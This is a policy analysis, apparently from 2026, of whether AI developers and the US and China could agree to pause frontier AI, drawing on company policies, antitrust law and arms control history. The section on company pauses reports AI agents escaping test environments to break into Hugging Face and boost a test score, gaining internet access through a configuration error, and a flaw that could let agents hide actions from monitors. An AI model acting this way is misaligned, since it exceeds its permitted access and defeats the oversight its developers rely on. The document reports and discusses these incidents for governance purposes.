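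The parties would also have to decide whether the surprise was evidence of cheating. Suppose one party is 90% sure that its rival is complying. It thinks a cheating rival would surprise it half the time, and a compliant one 10% of the time because its own estimates are poor. After the surprise, it should be about 64% sure that the rival is complying. In the worked stag hunt, it needs to be 44% sure to keep pausing if the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and 63% sure if the risk is 15%. It would therefore keep pausing in both cases, though only barely in the second. If its estimates were good enough that a compliant rival would surprise it only 2% of the time, its confidence would drop to about 26%, and it would start racing in both cases. Better intelligence therefore makes false alarms rarer, but makes each one more likely to end the pause.

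An agreement could require an inspection after any unexpected advance and forbid the other parties to resume development until the inspection ended. Inspectors would have to work quickly, because companies have reacted to rivals' advances within weeks. Google's executives met within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, Altman declared a code red about two weeks after Gemini 3, and OpenAI had a reply to Mythos within one week. The fastest replies used work already well advanced, so the parties should also declare any finished models they are holding back.

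Sharing progress data would make surprises less common. According to Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), in November 2026 Pachocki published some of OpenAI's internal training curves and urged other companies to adopt a common measure of how well their models predict data, as a basis for pacing. A rival that had seen such curves for months would be less likely to mistake steady progress for a breakout. It would also know exactly when it had caught up, so the parties would need to start sharing while the agreement still looked secure.

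## Restraint among AI companies

AI companies were promising restraint well before the calls for a joint slowdown in 2026, but their written safety policies released them from those promises if a rival did not show the same restraint.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, sets out the safeguards the company must have before it trains or releases models with certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic originally committed to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. But under the version in force in 2025, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer was about to pass the same danger level without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

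Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, weakened the company's promise to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a clause much like Anthropic's old exception. When OpenAI announced the April 2025 version, it said "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

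In a stag hunt, it makes sense to stop pausing once a rival races, so these clauses aren't necessarily cynical. But one reckless developer could release all the others from their promises. Anthropic's newer condition also fails when rivals are nearly level, which is when most race models predict the strongest pressure to cut corners.

In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Several well-resourced companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic would not have to act until someone could verify that the others had. Still, the offer went further than any company had gone in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked all AI companies to stop training for six months. Tens of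 thousands of people signed the appeal, but no company paused.

### The July letter and the September essay

By July 2026 the pressure was coming from inside the companies. More than 1,200 employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking for the means to slow down. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior staff at Google DeepMind and Meta. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

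Personal comments collected by The Decoder show that the signatories agreed on very little. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said survival depended on slowing the race. People with such different views could all sign because the letter asked for a way to slow AI development but did not ask anyone to slow down.

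Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, set out a three-step plan. Anthropic promised to take the first step alone, by giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". The second step included common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.

The third step was agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei ranked the options by difficulty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, a speed limit on self-improvement harder still, and a full pause hardest. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

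He also acknowledged that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead and China didn't slow down too, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Suppose the lead is six months. If American companies halved their pace and Chinese companies kept theirs, the lead would be gone in a year.

According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed ninety minutes later, and Hassabis said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman made the most specific commitment of the three, which was to match Anthropic's promise on evaluators.

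Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company that acts cautiously without joining a pause gives its rivals no promise to rely on. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, everyone would know that their call for a slowdown was a bid for "regulatory capture", or bending regulation to their own advantage.

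### What the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work in 2026 after their own systems misbehaved. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a locked test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

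| Company and date | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to release | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Riskier reinforcement-learning environments; it also halted outside cybersecurity evaluations | Several weeks for the training environments |
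| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training of its most capable models, and their evaluation and use with tools | 11 days, until 1 October |

The August details come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Axios, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

OpenAI then had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from their restricted environments and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents had found, then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models.

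OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to restart. Three weeks later, the safety research groups METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

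These pauses show that a company will stop valuable work when it fears losing control of its own systems. They are much weaker evidence that companies would keep a pause agreement. A model that OpenAI couldn't contain was an immediate danger to OpenAI itself, so it had reason to stop whatever its rivals did. The pauses also gave rivals little advantage. A rival progressing at twice last year's speed would have gained in 11 days what took about three weeks last year. A year-long pause would be a much harder test of restraint. Even in August, OpenAI's researchers seem to have moved much of their computing power to models that the restriction did not cover.

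There is no clear evidence that a rival exploited either of OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic kept working. The Indian Express reports that it completed one training run in August or September and another in September or October. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's second pause, but the model must have been well advanced before OpenAI stopped, so the timing doesn't suggest that Anthropic sped up in response. Rivals had little time to react to the second pause, since OpenAI disclosed it only about six days before it ended.

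OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed. This delay is more worrying for a future agreement, because a rival that had paused in return and relied on public announcements could have stayed idle for three weeks while OpenAI trained.

Anthropic was developing AI faster than a year earlier even while Amodei was calling for a slowdown, according to METR's findings. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. But most of the period METR studied came before Amodei's essay, so the estimate can't show whether Anthropic changed course afterwards.

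### Letting outsiders in

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these limits how fast a company may develop AI, and the accord is voluntary.

Anthropic had begun to carry out its own promise by mid-October. It gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The employees could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public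 without revealing the redacted material.

Other evaluators got less independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with the company, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter.

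OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced pilots with four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far.
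- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had pledged. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo may speak to, and Transluce can access only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

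In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to hold them, but thinks the company may be retreating from Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilots as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

By late November, the first step of Amodei's plan was under way at two companies, with real access at one and narrower access at the other. The second step, a shared limit on progress, was still a proposal. The evaluators' main job is to find dangerous behaviour, but they could probably also tell a rival whether training has stopped. METR took 11 weeks to examine Anthropic's pace, which would fit within the response windows in Gan's example, but it needed Anthropic's invitation to start. Under a pause agreement, every party would have to admit inspectors and let them report what the others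 needed to know.

### What pulls companies back towards racing

A company that stops training can keep selling its existing models, so it loses little revenue at first. It loses customers when a rival that kept training releases a better model. A pause can therefore look affordable for a few weeks, then become steadily harder to defend inside the company.

Selling shares adds to the pressure, because investors pay for expected growth. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the September calls for a slowdown. OpenAI's decision to stay private in 2026 removed one source of pressure, at least for a while, but existing investors are still another. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists directors' duties to their company among the legal risks of joining a slowdown.

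The incentive extends well beyond the companies. Axios put the share of the American stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%. The companies know that a government enforcing a pause would risk a fall in share prices.

Staff could push for or against a pause. Many employees signed the July letter, and a resignation helped prompt the September calls. But researchers who own shares lose money if their company falls behind, and those who want to work on the most capable models might leave a company that paused and join one that didn't.

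### Is antitrust law a real obstacle?

Amodei wrote that the American government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between competitors. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that the companies approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

Felstead makes the strongest case that AI companies need some antitrust protection. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as limits on output, without considering any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

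Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help the companies in an antitrust case. The Supreme Court once rejected a professional association's claim that competitive bidding among engineers would endanger the public. Companies could also face triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

How serious the problem is depends on the form of the pause. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose that developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and describe four versions. Felstead's assessment of them comes out roughly as follows:

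| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure | Low |
| Developers agree with one another to pause | High |
| Each developer contracts with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Intermediate |
| The law requires developers to pause | Largely disappears |

A voluntary pause is the easiest kind for AI companies to abandon. A formal agreement with commitments, inspections and penalties would be harder to cheat on, but a court could use those features as evidence of collusion.

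Competition officials from both parties doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, who now leads the division, offered to meet any company with a concern. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety and said OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

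The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of cooperation. Companies can probably share information about threats under existing law, and a 2014 government statement on cybersecurity supports this. But Mondaq notes that the statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Antitrust law is therefore a weak reason for a company to keep evaluators out or refuse to slow down alone, though it is a real obstacle to a binding joint pause.

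Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that even uncertainty about antitrust law can discourage cooperation. Companies could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. In a later article for Lawfare, Felstead suggested that federal agencies could also promise, in new guidance, to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. As late as November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was still asking contributors whether a coordinated slowdown counted as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

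### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that a request for both regulation and an antitrust exemption should make everyone "deeply suspicious", because new rules could stop other companies from entering the market. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would set limits for everybody. Cohere competes with those companies, so he also has an interest in the outcome.

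Whether the critics are right depends on the rules. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would hold back the leaders and let smaller companies catch up. Requiring expensive evaluations and licences for every developer would hold back smaller companies and help the leaders stay ahead.

If a slowdown made the leading AI companies more profitable, for instance by letting them spend less on computing power, they would have less reason to break it. The public would then get a more durable pause but weaker competition. The fall in AI stocks suggests that investors expected a slowdown to cost the industry money, although those stocks may include chipmakers, which would lose sales even if AI developers gained.

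### Lawsuits and legal limits

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If courts make companies pay for such incidents, careless development becomes more expensive. But a company that secretly broke a pause without causing an incident might pay nothing, and damages that seem large today could be small compared with what a company could gain near the self-improvement threshold.

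A law requiring developers to stop at specified capability levels would penalise the violation itself. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution to the antitrust problem, though the least likely in the near term. Such a law would also bind companies that had never promised to slow down, but an American law could not stop a developer in China.

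## What past arms control agreements show

An agreement between the United States and China could cover developers in both countries. Rival states have limited their weapons by agreement before, and four of those agreements show what can go wrong.

| Agreement | Gain from defecting | Time needed | When the others knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Better warheads | About five weeks, after many months of preparation | At once, when the tests resumed | American tests two weeks later |
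| Washington naval treaties, 1922–36 | A stronger navy in the Pacific | About four years per battleship | Two years ahead, because Japan gave notice | Britain and the United States built bigger ships |
| Biological Weapons Convention, from 1975 | Uncertain | None, since the Soviet Union already had such weapons | Suspicion after 4 years, good evidence after 14 | Private pressure, then a Russian admission |
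| Iran nuclear deal, from 2016 | A first nuclear weapon | A year for the uranium | At once, because both sides acted openly | Sanctions, and later airstrikes |

### The nuclear test moratorium

In August 1958 the United States offered to stop nuclear testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, with talks on a permanent ban to begin on 31 October. All three carried out last-minute tests in September and October before pausing, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). An AI pause announced months ahead would encourage a similar rush.

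The nuclear testing moratorium was not a treaty and had no inspectors. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*). The Soviet Union had said it would not test unless the West did.

The Soviet Union had no decisive weapon in prospect when it broke the pause on nuclear testing on 1 September 1961. An American intelligence estimate written that week, the Office of the Historian's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), lists growing technical reasons to test, of which missile defence was probably the most urgent. According to the estimate, new designs were very unlikely to change Soviet military strength within months. It also gives a major role to the crisis over West Berlin, because tests were a forceful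 way to frighten the West. Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume testing first and take the blame.

The estimate puts the Soviet decision in late July, about five weeks before the first test. The Soviet Union could move that fast because it had been preparing its test sites for many months. Kennedy answered with an underground test in mid-September but did not test in the atmosphere until the following spring. The Harvard Crimson reported that he would not risk another uninspected moratorium because, he said, scientists can't be expected to keep preparing tests that may never take place.

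A party that sincerely pauses may lose some of its ability to respond, while one that plans to cheat keeps its staff ready. Inspectors would have to look for preparations as well as forbidden training runs. In 1963, Kennedy postponed some underground tests in Nevada during negotiations but kept the programme ready to resume at any time (*Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*).

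### The Washington naval treaties

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and other large warships. Japan accepted three fifths of the American and British tonnage. A treaty signed in London in 1930 added limits on smaller warships.

Countries had little to gain from secretly breaking naval limits because a battleship took years to build, usually in plain view. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that the British Admiralty considered inspections unnecessary for counting ships. Some Japanese cruisers exceeded their tonnage limit, but the Admiralty thought spies would notice any violation large enough to matter.

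Japan left the Washington treaty openly, giving notice in December 1934 that ended the treaty on 31 December 1936, the earliest date its terms allowed. No new weapon was about to give Japan command of the sea, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the exit to political change in Japan. The army had seized Manchuria in 1931, naval officers had murdered the prime minister in 1932, and the navy had forced out many of the admirals who supported the treaties.

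The date may have mattered too, because a ban on building new battleships also expired at the end of 1936 and every navy was getting ready to build again. This looks a little like a game in which cooperation breaks down early because the players know which round is the last, although many Japanese officers had resented the ratio limiting their fleet from the start.

After leaving the naval treaties, Japan built the battleship *Yamato* behind screens. American intelligence knew that a new ship was under construction but badly underestimated its size and guns. Counting ships was easier than measuring them, just as counting data centres would be easier than measuring what they produce. But *Yamato* took about four years to complete, which gave the United States and Britain time to relax their own limits and build larger ships.

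### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The United States renounced its own biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its secret programme, largely through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines.

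Cheating offered a doubtful military gain to a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. But it was easy, because the Soviet Union already had the factories and nobody had the right to inspect them. Some Soviet officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating. The timing gives some support to the claim that restraint weakens as a prize gets closer, because the expansion began just as genetic engineering seemed likely to make new kinds of weapon possible.

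In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States voiced its suspicions the next year, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got good evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. They raised the matter privately, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the programme in 1992.

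Tens of thousands of people worked in that programme, so it may be too optimistic to hope that someone will quickly expose a large secret project. An AI project would leave traces that a vaccine factory doesn't, such as its demand for chips and electricity, but it could also do far more damage in 14 years.

NIPP (2026), an occasional paper from a hawkish American think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The quiet handling of Pasechnik's evidence fits this account, but the response to the 1961 Soviet tests does not, perhaps because nobody could dispute that the tests had happened.

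### The Iran nuclear deal

Under the 2015 deal, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and accepted extra monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. Power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, and a weapon needs about 90%.

The official estimates of breakout time below are for producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They come from two Congressional Research Service reports, *Iran's Nuclear Program* and *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), and from testimony by Pentagon official Colin Kahl, which The Jerusalem Post reported.

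| When | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|
| Before the deal | 2–3 months |
| Under the deal | At least 12 months |
| March 2022 | As little as 1 week |
| Early 2023 (Kahl) | About 12 days |
| May 2025 | Probably less than 1 week |

These figures are for Iran using its declared plants, though American officials thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. Estimates of the additional time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon ranged from several months to a year.

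The United States was the first to leave the Iran nuclear deal, in May 2018, after Donald Trump had replaced the president who negotiated it. Breakout time was then about as long as the deal could make it. Iran kept to the main limits for another year. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* says Iran began to exceed them gradually in mid-2019 and stopped recognising most of them by January 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* says these violations looked carefully calibrated to gain leverage over Washington. Inspectors confirmed the violations at once, but Iran was not trying to hide them.

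Iran then spent more than three years within about two weeks of having enough material for a bomb, yet American intelligence still judged in 2025 that it was not building one. That counts against the idea that a party will seize an advantage as soon as it can. However, fear of an attack may have held Iran back, and it would still have had to turn the uranium into a weapon.

State Department officials said that returning to the Iran nuclear deal would not restore the full one-year breakout time, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. A developer that broke an AI pause and later rejoined it would likewise keep what it had learned.

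Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). They also ended most inspections. Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the attacks began (Libnanews, 2026, *Iran*). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, still doesn't know exactly where that plant is.

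A second war began in February 2026. In June the two sides signed a memorandum in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the deal gave inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit them (Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026)). By mid-November inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. The agency had lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material.

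Grossi told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to rebuild the damaged plants. The strikes may therefore have lengthened Iran's breakout time, but they also made a secret programme harder to find.

### Why inspections can be dangerous

Iran says IAEA inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens to attack it (JNS, *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*). Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, suggested that the IAEA probably wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). This may be an excuse, but Coe and Vaynman think such fears explain why arms control is so rare.

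In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. A deal is possible only if monitoring is good enough to deter secret arming but doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. If deterring secret arming requires more openness than that limit allows, no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would be possible however great the temptation to cheat. A state that immediately detects the other side's breakout is no worse off than it would have been without a deal. Temptation alone therefore doesn't rule out a pause, even near the self-improvement threshold.

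Greater temptation requires closer monitoring. Suppose that arming costs nothing and that, if it succeeds, it gains the cheating state five times what the two states save by having a deal. By Coe and Vaynman's formula, if a secret effort has a 5% chance of succeeding in each period, monitors need at least a 21% chance of detecting it in that period. At a 10% chance of success they need 44%, and at 15% they need 71%. If monitoring with more than a 50% chance of detection would expose too much about the monitored state, a deal is possible in the first two cases but not in the third. As AI nears the self-improvement threshold, each month of cheating becomes more likely to succeed, so a pause could fail in the same way.

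Their evidence comes from three periods:

- **Iraq after 1991.** Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams while helping his opponents. On captured tapes, he and his officials discuss whether particular inspections would endanger the regime.
- **Between the world wars.** The powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or aircraft. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had.
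- **The Cold War.** A proposed freeze on nuclear forces failed in 1964, but satellites later made a similar agreement possible. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. The final treaty protected the most sensitive sites.

Burr and Montford add an example from the test ban talks. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, the kind for which the United States had demanded inspections.

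The Iraqi evidence is the most vivid, but the claim that full inspections would have prevented the 2003 war is speculative, since the United States had other reasons to want Saddam Hussein gone. The Biological Weapons Convention also fits Coe and Vaynman's theory poorly. They predict no deal when intelligence is too weak and inspections are unacceptable, yet states signed the convention anyway, and the Soviet Union used it as cover for a biological weapons program.

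### Inspecting data centres

A large data centre resembles a battleship in being big, slow to build and easy to see, so governments could monitor a limit on new sites mostly with their own satellites and spies. Its chips are harder to monitor because they can serve customers one week and train a forbidden model the next, much as aircraft factories in the 1930s could switch quickly from civilian to military production. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states want to restrain the military use of a technology without giving up its civilian value.

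Inspectors who could tell the two uses apart might also learn how the models work, what customers are doing with them, and which power lines an attacker could cut to disable the site. Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence even though it had invited METR in. Inspectors from a rival government would see less than METR did unless a treaty required more access.

The missile treaty suggests a way to check compliance without exposing secrets. The United States proposed a sensor for a Soviet factory that also made permitted missiles. It would show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. The monitoring equipment proposed for data centres would work on the same principle, but it isn't ready. A neutral inspectorate could also help, provided that it kept out both sides' spies, unlike the one in Iraq, which American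 spies joined.

Governments could also keep military and intelligence work out of the inspected buildings. Similarly, the Iran deal provided thorough monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. The uninspected sites would need a strict cap on their computing power, which the other side could check only roughly. If governments took over AI development as the threshold approached, more of it would probably move to these sites.

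Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the harm to security from exposure. If that harm were as large for each country as the resources it spends on inspections, the total burden would double, which is enough to rule out cooperation in the standard example.

### Did agreements fail when the prize was nearest?

None of these four agreements failed because a party was about to gain a decisive advantage. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in large part because of the Berlin crisis, and the military's growing power at home was much of the reason Japan withdrew. The United States left the Iran deal after an election, and the Soviet biological weapons programme never stopped. However, Jane Vaynman's later research finds that domestic political uncertainty can also make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

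The attacks on Iran are the best support for the claim. Israel and the United States attacked when Iran's breakout time was down to days, and Israel said it had to act before Iran could build a bomb. Iran's rivals gave up restraint because Iran was close to a bomb, even though American intelligence thought Iran hadn't decided to build one.

Four failures can't show how often agreements fail, and other agreements lasted much longer. The missile treaty survived more than thirty years. The record also leaves out the hardest cases, because states may never sign an agreement to give up a decisive advantage. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, rejected it.

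The parties to these agreements also understood the weapons they were limiting. Both superpowers had hydrogen bombs before the moratorium, and the Iran negotiators could calculate breakout time from the number of centrifuges and the stock of uranium. There is no equivalent calculation for AI. An AI system might also help build its successor, which no one expected of a battleship or a warhead, so these cases probably make detecting a violation late look safer than it would be under an AI pause.

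## The United States and China, compared with companies

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither had promised to slow development, and President Trump had rejected the idea.

### Where the two governments stand

The two governments held a first dialogue on AI during their trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it. After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both sides announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and promised another exchange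 by November, while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would take place in November.

United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments then set the meeting for 27 November. Bessent had said on 10 November that he wanted to prevent misunderstandings and expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He announced no plan to discuss the pace of development.

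Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

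Trump's refusal to slow down was much clearer. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The day after the Shenzhen meeting he said the two countries could work together on safeguards, but added, "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). That is closer to a winner-take-all belief than his earlier talk of dominance was. Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of international trade, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead.

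Chinese officials express concern about losing control of AI, but prominent Chinese advisers oppose a slowdown. Several spoke at a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said that recursive self-improvement had already begun but did not think slowing down was the right response. Xue's view shows that someone can believe the threshold is very near without wanting a pause, though none of these statements is a government decision.

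The official talks are still near the bottom of Amodei's ladder of international agreements. The third rung, just below a full pause, is the speed limit on self-improvement. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods relates to the second rung, testing models before release, but comparing methods doesn't oblige anyone to use them. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

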